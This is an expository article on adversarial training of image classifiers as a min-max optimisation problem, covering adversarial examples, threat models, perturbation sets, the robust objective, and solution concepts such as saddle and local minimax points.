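# Adversarial training as a min-max problem: its formulation, difficulty and cost

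## From ordinary training to training against an adversary

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model withstand deliberate tampering with its inputs. During training, a program simulates an attacker by altering each input, within set limits, to make the model's error as large as possible, and the model learns from the altered input. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers after finding, in 2013, that changes too slight to notice could make an accurate network mislabel a picture. Ordinary training only adjusts the model's parameters to minimize error. Adversarial training is a min-max problem because it minimizes the error on inputs altered to maximize that same error.

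### Training as the minimisation of an average

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cat". In a neural network, the function depends on many adjustable numbers called weights, written together as θ. The network computes a probability for every possible label and returns the most probable one. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how poorly the network's output for the input x matches the correct label y, so a lower value is better. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training does not use the number of mistakes as the loss, though that would seem more natural, because the count stays the same under almost any tiny change of the weights and so doesn't show which way to move them.

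Ideally the loss would be low on average over every input the classifier will ever meet. Nobody knows that distribution, so practitioners minimise the average over the n training examples they have, which Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019), in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, call the empirical risk:

f(θ) = (1/n) · [L(θ, x₁, y₁) + … + L(θ, xₙ, yₙ)]

The standard tool is gradient descent. The gradient ∇f(θ) lists the slope of f with respect to each weight and points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction, replacing θ with θ − η∇f(θ), where η is the step size. In practice, each step estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses the example f(x) = x², whose slope is 2x. With η = 0.2, each step multiplies x by 0.6, so x goes from 10 to 6, then to 3.6, and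 reaches about 0.06 after ten steps. With η = 1.1, each step multiplies x by −1.2, so x alternates in sign and moves farther from the minimum at zero.

Where the steps lead depends on the shape of the function. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph, as with x², and concave if the line never runs above it, as with −x². A local minimum is a point with no lower point nearby, and a global minimum is a point with no lower point anywhere. The function (x² − 1)² + 0.3x has a local minimum near x = 1 and a lower, global minimum near x = −1. Negating the function turns these into a local and a global maximum. Every local minimum of a convex function is also global, so going downhill is enough to minimise it. Likewise, going uphill is enough to maximise a concave function. The loss of a neural network, as a function of its weights,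 is not convex.

That rules out any general promise of reaching the best weights. A weaker promise survives, and Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, builds it on a bound called the descent lemma. Suppose the gradient of f never changes by more than K times the distance moved. Then one step of gradient descent satisfies

f(θ − η∇f(θ)) ≤ f(θ) − η(1 − Kη/2)·‖∇f(θ)‖²

where ‖∇f(θ)‖ is the length of the gradient. For any η between 0 and 2/K, the amount subtracted is positive unless the gradient is zero, so every step lowers f. (For x², K is 2 and the limit is 1, which is why 0.2 worked and 1.1 did not.) Cross-entropy cannot fall below zero, so the decreases cannot go on adding up forever, and the gradients have to shrink towards zero. Under mild further conditions, which Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*,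 sets out, the weights themselves settle at a stationary point, where no small move improves matters to first order.

A stationary point could still be a poor solution, and it might not even be a local minimum. Weissmann notes that small constant steps from a random start almost surely avoid stationary points where the function curves downwards in some direction, though the result doesn't limit how long the escape takes. The reassurance about bad local minima is mostly empirical. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) mentions a "folklore belief" that networks are trainable because their many local minima have very similar loss values, in which case it hardly matters which one the training reaches.

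In real training, the loss falls less steadily than the lemma suggests. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained a network with η = 0.01 on part of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Around step 2,900 the curvature of the loss passed 2/η, beyond which the lemma no longer guarantees that the loss will fall. The weights began to oscillate and the loss rose. Training did not diverge, because the oscillations themselves drove the curvature back down, and over the long run the loss kept falling. The paper also derives a smoothed version of the weights' path, along which the loss falls steadily. So the practical rule still roughly holds. The loss is one number that anyone can compute, and if it trends downwards, the training is working.

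### Small changes that mislead a classifier

A network with a low average loss can still have very high losses at particular inputs, including inputs right next to the training examples. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change to the image that would produce that label. The search succeeded for every network and image they tried, and the changes were hard to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

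Random noise is far less harmful than adversarial changes. For one small network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) were enough to make it misclassify the entire training set. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors. Inputs that cause errors are therefore rare near an image, but an optimiser finds them easily.

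Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect to many small changes adding up across the input's dimensions. Suppose a model multiplies each input number by a weight and sums the results. An attacker who may change each number by ε will raise it where the weight is positive and lower it where the weight is negative, so every change pushes the sum the same way. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the sum moves by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, if every weight has size 0.1 and every number may move by 0.03, well-chosen signs shift the sum by about 9, whereas random signs mostly cancel and typically shift it by less than 0.2. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. Their method, the fast gradient sign method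 (FGSM), takes a single step that changes each input number by ε in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient with respect to the input. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it raised a deep network's error rate to 89.4%.

They then trained a network of this kind on a mixture of clean and attacked images, generating fresh attacks as the weights changed. The error rate under attack fell to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size, and the error rate stayed between 86% and 91%. The drop therefore came from training on the worst changes rather than on altered images in general. However, the 17.9% was measured against only one weak attack, which had also generated the training examples.

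### Stating what the attacker may do

No classifier can withstand an attacker who may do anything, such as swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker's goal may be to cause any wrong label or a particular one. For example, someone who writes malware wants a detector to label it harmless, and has no use for a harmless program being labeled as malware. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models or objectives, because the rates measure different risks.

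The convention is to assume that the attacker knows the model completely, including its weights. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes this white-box setting as the most common one for evaluations, because it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence. Carlini and colleagues add an argument from cryptography that a defence which works only while its design is secret becomes unsafe once the design is known.

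A perturbation set defines the attacker's capabilities by listing the changes δ that the attacker may add to an input. Most research allows all changes of size at most ε in some norm, which is a way of measuring how large a list of numbers is. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest entry, ignoring signs. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The most common setting for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. A digital image usually stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so one step of brightness becomes 1/255. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may change every colour value of every pixel by up to eight steps at once. A value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. A value of 3 can go no lower than 0, because the result must be a valid image. Attack programs enforce this by clipping, as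 *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set this limit for their standard benchmark, along with 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet and an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The ℓ2 limit allows the attacker to change every value by about two steps, or just one value by half the full range.

Keeping ε small is meant to preserve the correct label, so that any change in the classifier's answer is a mistake. But small perturbations only crudely approximate what real attackers do. Attackers can rotate an image, put a sticker on a road sign or rewrite a program. A bound on pixel values covers none of these, so a model that is robust within the bound can still fail against them. Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-bounded threat model is "highly limited", but defend it by arguing that a model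 that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too.

A threat model lets researchers report two accuracy figures for one classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a CIFAR-10 network that had only ordinary training and has a clean accuracy of 94.78%. Its robust accuracy is 0.0% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at ε = 8/255.

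### When the attacker moves second

Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) argue in their lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, that results like this should not be surprising. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over a fixed distribution of inputs, and that objective does not include an attacker. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed data. An attack uses the same methods to adjust the input so that the loss rises, while the weights stay fixed.

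Adversarial training combines the two, and the order of moves matters. The defender commits to weights θ, then the attacker sees them and picks the worst allowed change for each image. The defender therefore has to lower the robust loss φ(θ), the average of the highest losses the attacker can reach. This is still one number for each choice of weights, but there is no simple way to compute it. Finding φ(θ) for a single θ means solving a separate maximisation for every training image, and the loss is not concave in δ, so going uphill may end at a local maximum well below the true worst case. Trying every possibility is infeasible, because with 17 whole-number settings for each of 3,072 values, a CIFAR-10 image has roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted variants. Random sampling doesn't help either. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have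 less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, and an attacker needs only that one failure. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for very small networks, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general.

In practice, the defender can measure only the loss that a particular attack reaches, which may be lower than φ(θ) but never higher. A falling loss is therefore a less reliable sign of progress than in ordinary training, because the model may have become more robust or the attack may have become worse at finding its weak points. Treating the two sides as players who each take gradient steps does not solve this problem, because one player's progress is the other's setback. Letcher cites the lack of a suitable measure of progress as a main obstacle to proving that such procedures converge.

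Anyone who trains a robust model faces these difficulties in a certain order. The first step is to write the objective as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations. Since neither the minimum nor the maximum can be found exactly, the next step is to determine what counts as a solution and how hard even an approximate one is to find. Training then requires a usable approximation to the worst perturbation, a function for the attacker to maximise, and a rule for updating the weights in response. One needs a trained model to compare the computation used with the robustness gained and the clean accuracy lost, and to ask how much of the method carries over from images to language models.

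## Writing robust training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues write the defender's task, lowering the robust loss φ(θ), as

min over θ of φ(θ), where φ(θ) = E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Take an input x with correct label y. The attacker picks a perturbation δ from the perturbation set S and adds it to x, and L measures how badly the network with weights θ labels the result. The correct label is still y. "Max" keeps only the worst δ. E stands for the expected value, the average over all pairs (x, y) that the classifier might meet. As in ordinary training, the average in practice runs over the n training examples:

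(1/n) · [max L(θ, x₁ + δ₁, y₁) + … + max L(θ, xₙ + δₙ, yₙ)]

The inner maximisation finds the worst δ for fixed weights, and the outer minimisation chooses the weights. Mądry and colleagues point out that these are two familiar tasks, attacking a given network and training a robust one.

### One perturbation for each example

Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker can look at each image and choose a separate δ for it. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) describes the attacker's move as a function δ(x, y) that assigns a perturbation to every example. With 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images of 3,072 numbers each, the attacker controls about 154 million numbers. But the choice of δ for one image doesn't affect the choice for another, so the maximisation splits into 50,000 separate problems,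 and each training step only has to handle those in its current batch.

Moving the maximum outside the average gives a different problem, in which a single δ has to serve for every image:

min over θ of max over δ ∈ S of E[ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Such a shared δ is called a universal perturbation. It suits an attacker who cannot react to each input, such as someone who puts a semi-transparent sticker on a camera lens and so alters every picture in the same way. It is also a weaker attack than choosing a separate perturbation for each input. Suppose two images each have a loss of 1. Perturbation A raises the loss of one image to 3 and does nothing to the other, and perturbation B does the reverse. The average loss is 3 if each image gets its own perturbation, but only 2 if they must share one.

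*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) proves that the ordinary loss is always at most the worst shared-perturbation loss, which is always at most the per-example robust loss. The first inequality holds because an attacker can set the shared δ to zero, and the second because an attacker who chooses a separate δ for each image can choose the same one every time. Per-example training therefore also protects against universal perturbations, but it guards against more than it needs to, and in the paper's experiments this noticeably reduced performance on clean images.

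The weaker attack, a single shared δ, is harder to compute because evaluating it means running a large part of the dataset through the network. Mummadi and colleagues compromise by splitting each batch into small groups whose images share a perturbation. Larger groups bring the training loss closer to the true shared-perturbation loss. Mummadi and colleagues also cap the attacker's loss at −log 0.2, about 1.6, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Without a cap, the best shared δ may produce extremely large losses on a few images and leave the rest correctly labelled. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) instead updates one perturbation alongside the weights, which adds almost no computation to ordinary training. Mummadi and colleagues doubt whether a perturbation that changes so gradually can adapt quickly enough as the weights change.

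Papers do not always distinguish the two problems. *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex–nonconcave minimax problems* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives adversarial training as its leading example and credits it to Mądry and colleagues, but its formula has one shared perturbation. Anyone judging a claim of robustness should check whether the maximum is inside or outside the average.

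### What a small robust loss guarantees

If the robust loss is small, no allowed attack does much damage, whatever method the attacker uses to find it. Mądry and colleagues chose the objective for this reason. Earlier defences often targeted known attacks and gave no assurance against new ones.

With cross-entropy loss, a network that picks the wrong label gives the correct one a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least log 2, or about 0.693. If the highest loss within the perturbation set is below 0.693 for some image, the network labels every permitted version of that image correctly. An average robust loss of 0.07 means that attacks can succeed on at most about 10% of images, because a larger share would raise the average above 0.07. If the average is above 0.693, this argument gives no guarantee, although many images may still be safe.

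The guarantee covers only perturbations in S, so a network with a tiny robust loss at ε = 8/255 might still fail at 9/255. It also requires the true maximum of the loss over S to be small, and a single attack may not reach that maximum. Finally, a low average robust loss on the training images does not ensure a low average on new images.

### The choices inside the objective

The formula leaves open the perturbation set, its size ε, the loss, and how much weight to give to unaltered inputs.

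The set of allowed changes should contain only those that preserve the correct label, since otherwise the model is trained to give wrong answers. The set's shape determines what the worst change looks like. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) compares three norms using a single gradient step. An ℓ∞ limit leads the attacker to change every input number by the same amount. An ℓ2 limit makes the changes proportional to the gradient. An ℓ1 limit, which bounds the sum of the sizes of the changes, concentrates them on one or a few numbers.

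Training can also perturb values inside the network. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) perturbed the output of an early layer instead of the image. On MNIST, a small network trained this way labelled 64.6% of images correctly under their strongest attack, compared with 86.2% for a somewhat larger network trained on perturbed images. They found that a small change to the image became a much larger change at the early layer, which the training had not prepared the network for.

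Setting ε to zero gives ordinary training. Raising ε never lowers φ(θ) for fixed weights, because the larger set contains the smaller one. Nearly everyone uses cross-entropy as the loss instead of the count of errors, and this choice matters more for the attacker than it might seem.

Many versions also keep some of the clean loss. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised α·L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)·L(θ, x + δ, y), with α = 0.5 in all their experiments. This is still a min-max problem, because the clean term does not depend on δ and so does not affect the attacker's choice of δ.

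Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a less obvious mixture, called TRADES. They start by splitting the errors under attack into two kinds. Suppose a network mislabels 15 out of 100 clean images, and an attacker can flip 30 of the 85 it gets right. The robust error is 45%, made up of a natural error of 15% and what they call a boundary error of 30%, from images that lie on the correct side of the decision boundary but too close to it. TRADES has a separate term for each. Writing p(x) for the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the labels, it minimises the average of

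L(p(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over δ ∈ S of L(p(x), p(x + δ))

The term before the plus sign is the ordinary loss. The second term compares the network's output on the altered image with its output on the original, so it penalises a change in the answer whether or not the original answer was right. A larger 1/λ puts more weight on stability relative to clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues set 1/λ to 1 or 6 in their main experiments.

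The stability term does not use the label, so unlabelled images can help with this part of training. The attack cannot start from the original image, because the two outputs are identical there, so the term is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a tiny random shift before the first step.

### From Wald to deep networks

The idea of minimising a worst case is much older than neural networks. The statistician Abraham Wald published a paper in 1939 that, according to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, defined loss functions, risk functions and minimax decision rules. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) considers an experimenter who must choose a decision rule without knowing the distribution that produced the data. The risk of a rule is its expected loss under a given distribution. A minimax rule minimises the highest risk over all the distributions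 considered possible.

Wald read this as a two-player game against Nature. The analogy seemed doubtful in one respect, since Nature doesn't try to make the experimenter fail, but Wald thought it not unreasonable to behave "as if Nature wanted to maximize the risk". This assumption is easier to justify in adversarial training, because there may be a real opponent.

Wald's maximum also covers the per-example problem, although it is over distributions and stands outside the average, which makes it look more like the shared-perturbation problem. Choosing the worst δ for each example separately is the same as choosing the worst function δ(x, y), and each such function turns the original distribution of images into a new one. The maximum is therefore over every distribution that an attacker can produce by moving each image within its perturbation set.

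Robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics, took up the same approach for problems with uncertain data. The modeller specifies a set that should contain the true data, then looks for the solution with the best worst case. Gambella and colleagues give the version for regression, where the opponent may add any allowed noise to the table of inputs. Shaham and colleagues list several cases in which the inner maximisation has a simple answer. In least-squares regression, for example, the opponent may change the table of inputs by at most γ, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the error is the square root of the sum of the squared residuals, the worst-case error is the ordinary error plus γ times the length of the weight vector. Statisticians had long added penalties of this kind to keep weights small, and researchers in robust optimisation showed that they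 also protect against noisy inputs.

Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that their training could be seen as minimising a worst-case error. In November 2015 two groups started from this view. Huang and colleagues objected that earlier methods were heuristic, and wrote training as the minimum over networks of a sum of maxima, one for each example. On MNIST, with perturbations of ℓ2 size 1.5, a convolutional network trained with their method labelled 96.3% of attacked images correctly, compared with 90.7% for one trained with Goodfellow's method and 51.9% after ordinary training. The comparison favours their method somewhat, because the test used the same type of ℓ2 attack as their training.

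Shaham and colleagues derived the same objective from robust optimisation and used it to explain the existing method. They called the exact inner maximisation "intractable in general" and replaced the loss with its tangent at the original input:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and g·δ is the sum of the products of matching entries in g and δ. If every entry of δ must lie between −ε and ε, the sum is largest when each entry equals ε times the sign of the matching entry of g, which is the FGSM perturbation. Training on FGSM examples is therefore the min-max problem with a linear approximation of the loss in the inner maximization. Training uses this approximation only to choose δ, then updates the weights using the network's actual loss at x + δ.

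Mądry and colleagues kept this objective in 2017 and credited its general form to Wald. They improved the inner maximization by taking many small gradient steps (projected gradient descent, or PGD) instead of one large one.

### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier with two labels, the inner maximisation can be solved exactly. Let y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of the score w·x + b. The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is correct. Logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two labels, equals log(1 + exp(−margin)), so the attacker maximises the loss by making the margin as low as possible.

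Adding δ changes the margin by y(w·δ). Each entry of δ can lower it by at most ε times the size of the matching weight, and does so when δ = −yε·sign(w). The total drop is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. The highest loss is therefore

log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁))

(Goodfellow and colleagues derived this result, but the formula they print multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which is correct only for y = +1.)

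Take w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5), b = 0 and y = 1. The margin is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the loss is 0.201. With ε = 0.25 in the ℓ∞ norm, the worst perturbation is (−0.25, 0.25), which moves the input to (0.75, 0.75). The margin falls by 0.25 × 3 to 0.75, and the loss rises to 0.387. The classifier is still right, and would remain so for any ε below 0.5. The other norms do less damage at the same ε:

| Limit on δ, with ε = 0.25 | Worst δ | Margin | Loss |
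|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | (0, 0) | 1.5 | 0.201 |
| ℓ1 | (−0.25, 0) | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.224, 0.112) | 0.941 | 0.329 |
| ℓ∞ | (−0.25, 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.387 |

FGSM finds the ℓ∞ perturbation exactly, although the tangent approximation gives a loss of only 0.338. The effect is much larger with hundreds of inputs instead of two. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and perturbations with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

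The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles the usual penalty on large weights, but it sits inside the loss, where a large margin can outweigh it. Multiplying the weights in the example by ten raises the worst-case margin to 7.5 and lowers the robust loss to about 0.0006, whereas an ordinary penalty of ε‖w‖₁ would add 7.5 to the loss. If ε were 0.6, the worst-case margin would start at −0.3, and multiplying the weights by ten would make it −3. Larger weights therefore help only when the worst-case margin is already positive. When a linear boundary separates the two classes perfectly, ordinary logistic regression has no best weights, because larger ones always lower the loss. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that the robust problem does have a finite solution if the gap between the classes is narrower than 2ε.

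They also prove that the robust problem is still convex in w. The term −y(w·x + b) is linear in the weights and ε‖w‖₁ is convex, so their sum is convex. Because log(1 + exp(z)) is convex and increasing, applying it to this sum gives another convex function. Averaging over examples also preserves convexity. Replacing the inner maximisation with the formula, as Balcan and colleagues describe, leaves an ordinary minimisation in which every local minimum is global.

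### What a hidden layer changes

The attacker's problem was easy in the linear case because the margin is linear in δ. The logistic loss is convex in δ, not concave, but it rises exactly when the margin falls, so the attacker can minimise the margin instead. Over a box, any local minimum of a linear function is also a global minimum, and the signs of the weights identify a corner where the margin is lowest. The formula fails with three or more classes because, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, usually no single perturbation lines up with the weight vectors of all the classes.

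In a network with a hidden layer, the direction that lowers the margin can itself depend on δ. Consider a network with one input and two hidden units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Let its score be

1 − 2·max(0, x) − 3·max(0, −x)

and take x = 0, y = 1 and ε = 0.25. Moving right lowers the margin from 1 to 0.5, for a loss of 0.474. Moving left lowers it to 0.25, for a loss of 0.576. Both ends are local maxima of the loss. An attack that starts slightly to the right of zero and follows the gradient ends at the right-hand one, and nothing in the slope there reveals that the other end is worse.

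This example has only two straight pieces, so checking both is enough to find the maximum. A realistic network has far too many pieces to check one by one. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* lists three approaches. Local search with gradients finds a loss that the attacker can reach, but it may be below the maximum. Combinatorial search finds the exact maximum. Convex relaxation replaces the problem with an easier one and gives an upper bound on the true maximum.

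The outer problem is also harder for a network than for a linear classifier. A linear classifier's robust loss is convex in the weights because it is a maximum of convex functions, and this would hold even without a formula for the worst δ. A network's loss is not convex in its weights even for a fixed δ, and taking the maximum over δ does not generally make it convex.

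## What would count as a solution

Nobody can compute the exact worst perturbations or the best weights for a large network, so training has to aim for something weaker, which in ordinary training is a stationary point of the loss. A min-max problem has several candidates for this weaker aim, because a pair (θ, δ) may suit one player but not the other, and because the result can depend on which player moves first. In the toy problems below, θ and δ are single numbers and f(θ, δ) is the loss.

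### Who moves first

Suppose the defender has two classifiers and the attacker has two perturbations, with these losses:

| | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Classifier 2 | 3 | 1 |

If the defender chooses first, the attacker picks the perturbation that suits the chosen classifier, and the loss is 3. If the attacker has to choose first, the loss is 1. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so for any f

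max over δ of [ min over θ of f(θ, δ) ] ≤ min over θ of [ max over δ of f(θ, δ) ]

To see why, take any θ and any δ. The lowest loss the defender can get against δ is at most f(θ, δ), which is at most the highest loss the attacker can get against θ. This holds for every pair, including the δ that maximizes the first quantity and the θ that minimizes the last.

The two sides are equal if f is continuous, convex in θ and concave in δ, and both players choose from closed, bounded and convex sets. John von Neumann proved the first theorem of this kind in 1928, and Maurice Sion published a more general one in 1958. A neural network's loss is neither convex in θ nor concave in δ, and the two sides can differ when even one of these properties is missing. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (Zhang, Poupart and Yu, 2022) gives the example θ⁴/4 − θ²/2 + θδ, which is linear in δ but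 not convex in θ. If the defender moves first, any θ other than 0 lets the attacker raise the loss without limit, so the defender picks θ = 0 and the loss is 0. If the attacker moves first, its best choice is δ = 0, and the defender then picks θ = 1 or −1, which gives a loss of −1/4.

Because of the gap, a network may look more robust than it is when tested on adversarial examples prepared before its weights were final, since such a test makes the attacker move first.

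### Saddle points, minimax points and stationary points

A solution to the problem as written is a global minimax point, a pair (θ*, δ*) where θ* minimises φ and δ* is a worst perturbation for θ*. Such a point always exists if f is continuous and both players choose from closed and bounded sets (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2020, *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*).

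A saddle point, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, has to satisfy a stricter condition. For every allowed θ and δ,

f(θ*, δ) ≤ f(θ*, δ*) ≤ f(θ, δ*)

so each player's choice is a best reply to the other's. Every saddle point is a global minimax point, but a saddle point can exist only if both orders of play give the same loss. The game with two classifiers has none, because in every cell of the table one player gains by switching. The function sin(θ + δ) doesn't even have a local one. It depends only on the sum, so any peak for the attacker is also a peak for the defender, who would rather leave it. Global minimax points are plentiful, though. Whatever θ is, the attacker can bring the sum to π/2 and the loss to 1.

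Finding global solutions is intractable in general, so most work uses local ones. A local saddle point satisfies the inequalities above for small moves only. Jin and colleagues objected that this definition ignores the order of play, and proposed the local minimax point instead. Here δ* must be a local maximum for θ*, and if the defender moves a short way, the attacker must be able to restore at least the old loss with a short move in reply. Formally, there must be a function h, with h(r) shrinking to zero as r does, such that for every small r and every θ and δ within r of θ* and δ*,

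f(θ*, δ) ≤ f(θ*, δ*) ≤ max over δ′ within h(r) of δ* of f(θ, δ′)

Their example is the loss −θ² + 5θδ − δ² at the point (0, 0), where it equals 0. If the attacker keeps δ at 0, the defender can lower the loss to −0.01 by moving θ to 0.1, so this is not a local saddle point. But the attacker can respond by moving δ to 0.1, which raises the loss to 0.03, so the defender gains nothing by moving and the point is local minimax.

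The weakest condition is first-order stationarity, where no small allowed move improves either player's objective to first order. Away from the edges of the allowed sets, this means both gradients are zero. At an edge, the loss may still increase in a direction the attacker isn't allowed to move. The worst perturbation for a linear classifier is an example, because it sits at a corner of the box of allowed perturbations.

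| Type of point | Defender's condition | Attacker's condition | Always exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global minimax | θ* minimises φ | δ* gives the highest loss for θ* | Yes |
| Saddle | θ* gives the lowest loss against δ* | δ* gives the highest loss for θ* | No |
| Local minimax | No small move helps once the attacker makes a small reply | δ* is a local maximum for θ* | No |
| Stationary | No small move helps to first order | No small move helps to first order | Yes |

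(The last column assumes a smooth loss and closed, bounded and convex sets.)

Every saddle point is a local saddle point, every local saddle point is local minimax, and every local minimax point is stationary. None of these implications can be reversed in general. But Zhang, Poupart and Yu show that in the convex-concave case, every stationary point away from the boundary of the domain is a saddle point, so the four notions coincide there.

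Without that structure, stationarity guarantees little, because the attacker's slope is zero at a minimum of the loss as well as at a maximum. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex—Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a regression problem in which the attacker sets the target value anywhere between −5 and 5. When the model's parameter and the target are both 0, the loss is 0 and neither player can improve to first order, yet the attacker could raise the loss to 12.5 by moving the target to either end of its range. The paper's algorithm provably finds stationary points for a broad class of problems, but the paper states that the attacker's part of such a point need not be even a local maximum. Proving that a training method converges to a stationary point therefore doesn't prove that the resulting model is robust.

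### A minimax point that is not stationary

In ordinary minimisation, every global minimum is also a local one. Jin and colleagues show that the same does not hold for minimax points, using

f(θ, δ) = 0.2θδ − cos δ, with θ between −1 and 1 and δ between −2π and 2π

At θ = 0 the loss is −cos δ, which has two equal peaks of height 1, at δ = π and δ = −π. A positive θ raises the right-hand peak and lowers the left-hand one, and a negative θ does the reverse. The attacker always takes the higher peak, so φ(θ) is roughly 1 + 0.63|θ|, a V shape with its lowest point at θ = 0. The global minimax points are therefore (0, π) and (0, −π). But the slope of f with respect to θ at (0, π) is 0.2π, or about 0.63, so the point is not stationary. Against δ = π alone, the defender would do better by lowering θ. That would be a mistake because the attacker would jump to the other peak, which no local definition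 allows for.

Local search can increase the defender's worst-case loss here. If both players start near (0, π) and make small improvements, the defender lowers θ until it reaches −1, while δ settles at about 2.94. The loss falls from 1 to 0.39, and neither player can gain by a small move, so this is a local saddle point. However, an attacker who searches further will find δ ≈ −3.34, where the loss is 1.65. The worst-case loss at the start was only 1.

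The answer also depends on the attacker's range. If δ could only lie between −2π and 0, the attacker could not reach the right-hand peak. φ would then fall steadily as θ rose, and the solution would be θ = 1, with a worst-case loss of 0.39.

Adversarial training probably often produces the same V shape, because reducing the loss at the worst perturbation lowers the maximum loss until another perturbation becomes equally bad. Jin and colleagues prove that a global minimax point is also local minimax if, for every θ, each local maximum over δ is a global one and f is strongly concave around it. The small one-hidden-layer network in the previous section violates this condition because its two local maxima have different losses.

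### Gradient steps that circle the solution

The obvious way to look for a solution is simultaneous gradient descent-ascent, in which the defender takes a step downhill in θ while the attacker takes a step uphill in δ. It fails on one of the simplest possible functions, f(θ, δ) = θδ. This function is linear in each variable, so it is convex-concave, and its only saddle point is (0, 0). The slope with respect to θ is δ, and the slope with respect to δ is θ, so one step of size η gives

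θ_new = θ − ηδ, δ_new = δ + ηθ

Squaring both and adding them makes the cross terms cancel:

θ_new² + δ_new² = (1 + η²)(θ² + δ²)

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1 the factor is about 1.005. Starting from (1, 0), the pair circles the origin about once every 63 steps, and after 100 steps its distance has grown from 1 to about 1.64. The loss keeps swinging between positive and negative, so it doesn't show the problem.

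Smaller steps slow the outward drift but cannot reverse it, since the factor always exceeds 1. Zhang, Poupart and Yu note that the process converges only if it starts at the solution, whether the step sizes are constant or changing. According to *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026), giving the two players different constant step sizes doesn't help either. If the players take turns, so that the attacker responds to the updated θ, the pair no longer drifts outward when the steps are small, but it still circles.

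Letting the attacker move faster does help for functions with more curvature in δ. Jin and colleagues make the attacker's steps γ times larger, which for small steps amounts to taking γ attack steps per weight update. As γ goes to infinity, the points where the process can stably settle are exactly the local minimax points, except in degenerate cases such as θδ, where the curvature in δ is zero. At any fixed γ, the process may settle at points that are not local minimax, or fail to settle at points that are. The result for large γ gives some theoretical support for running several attack steps before each weight update.

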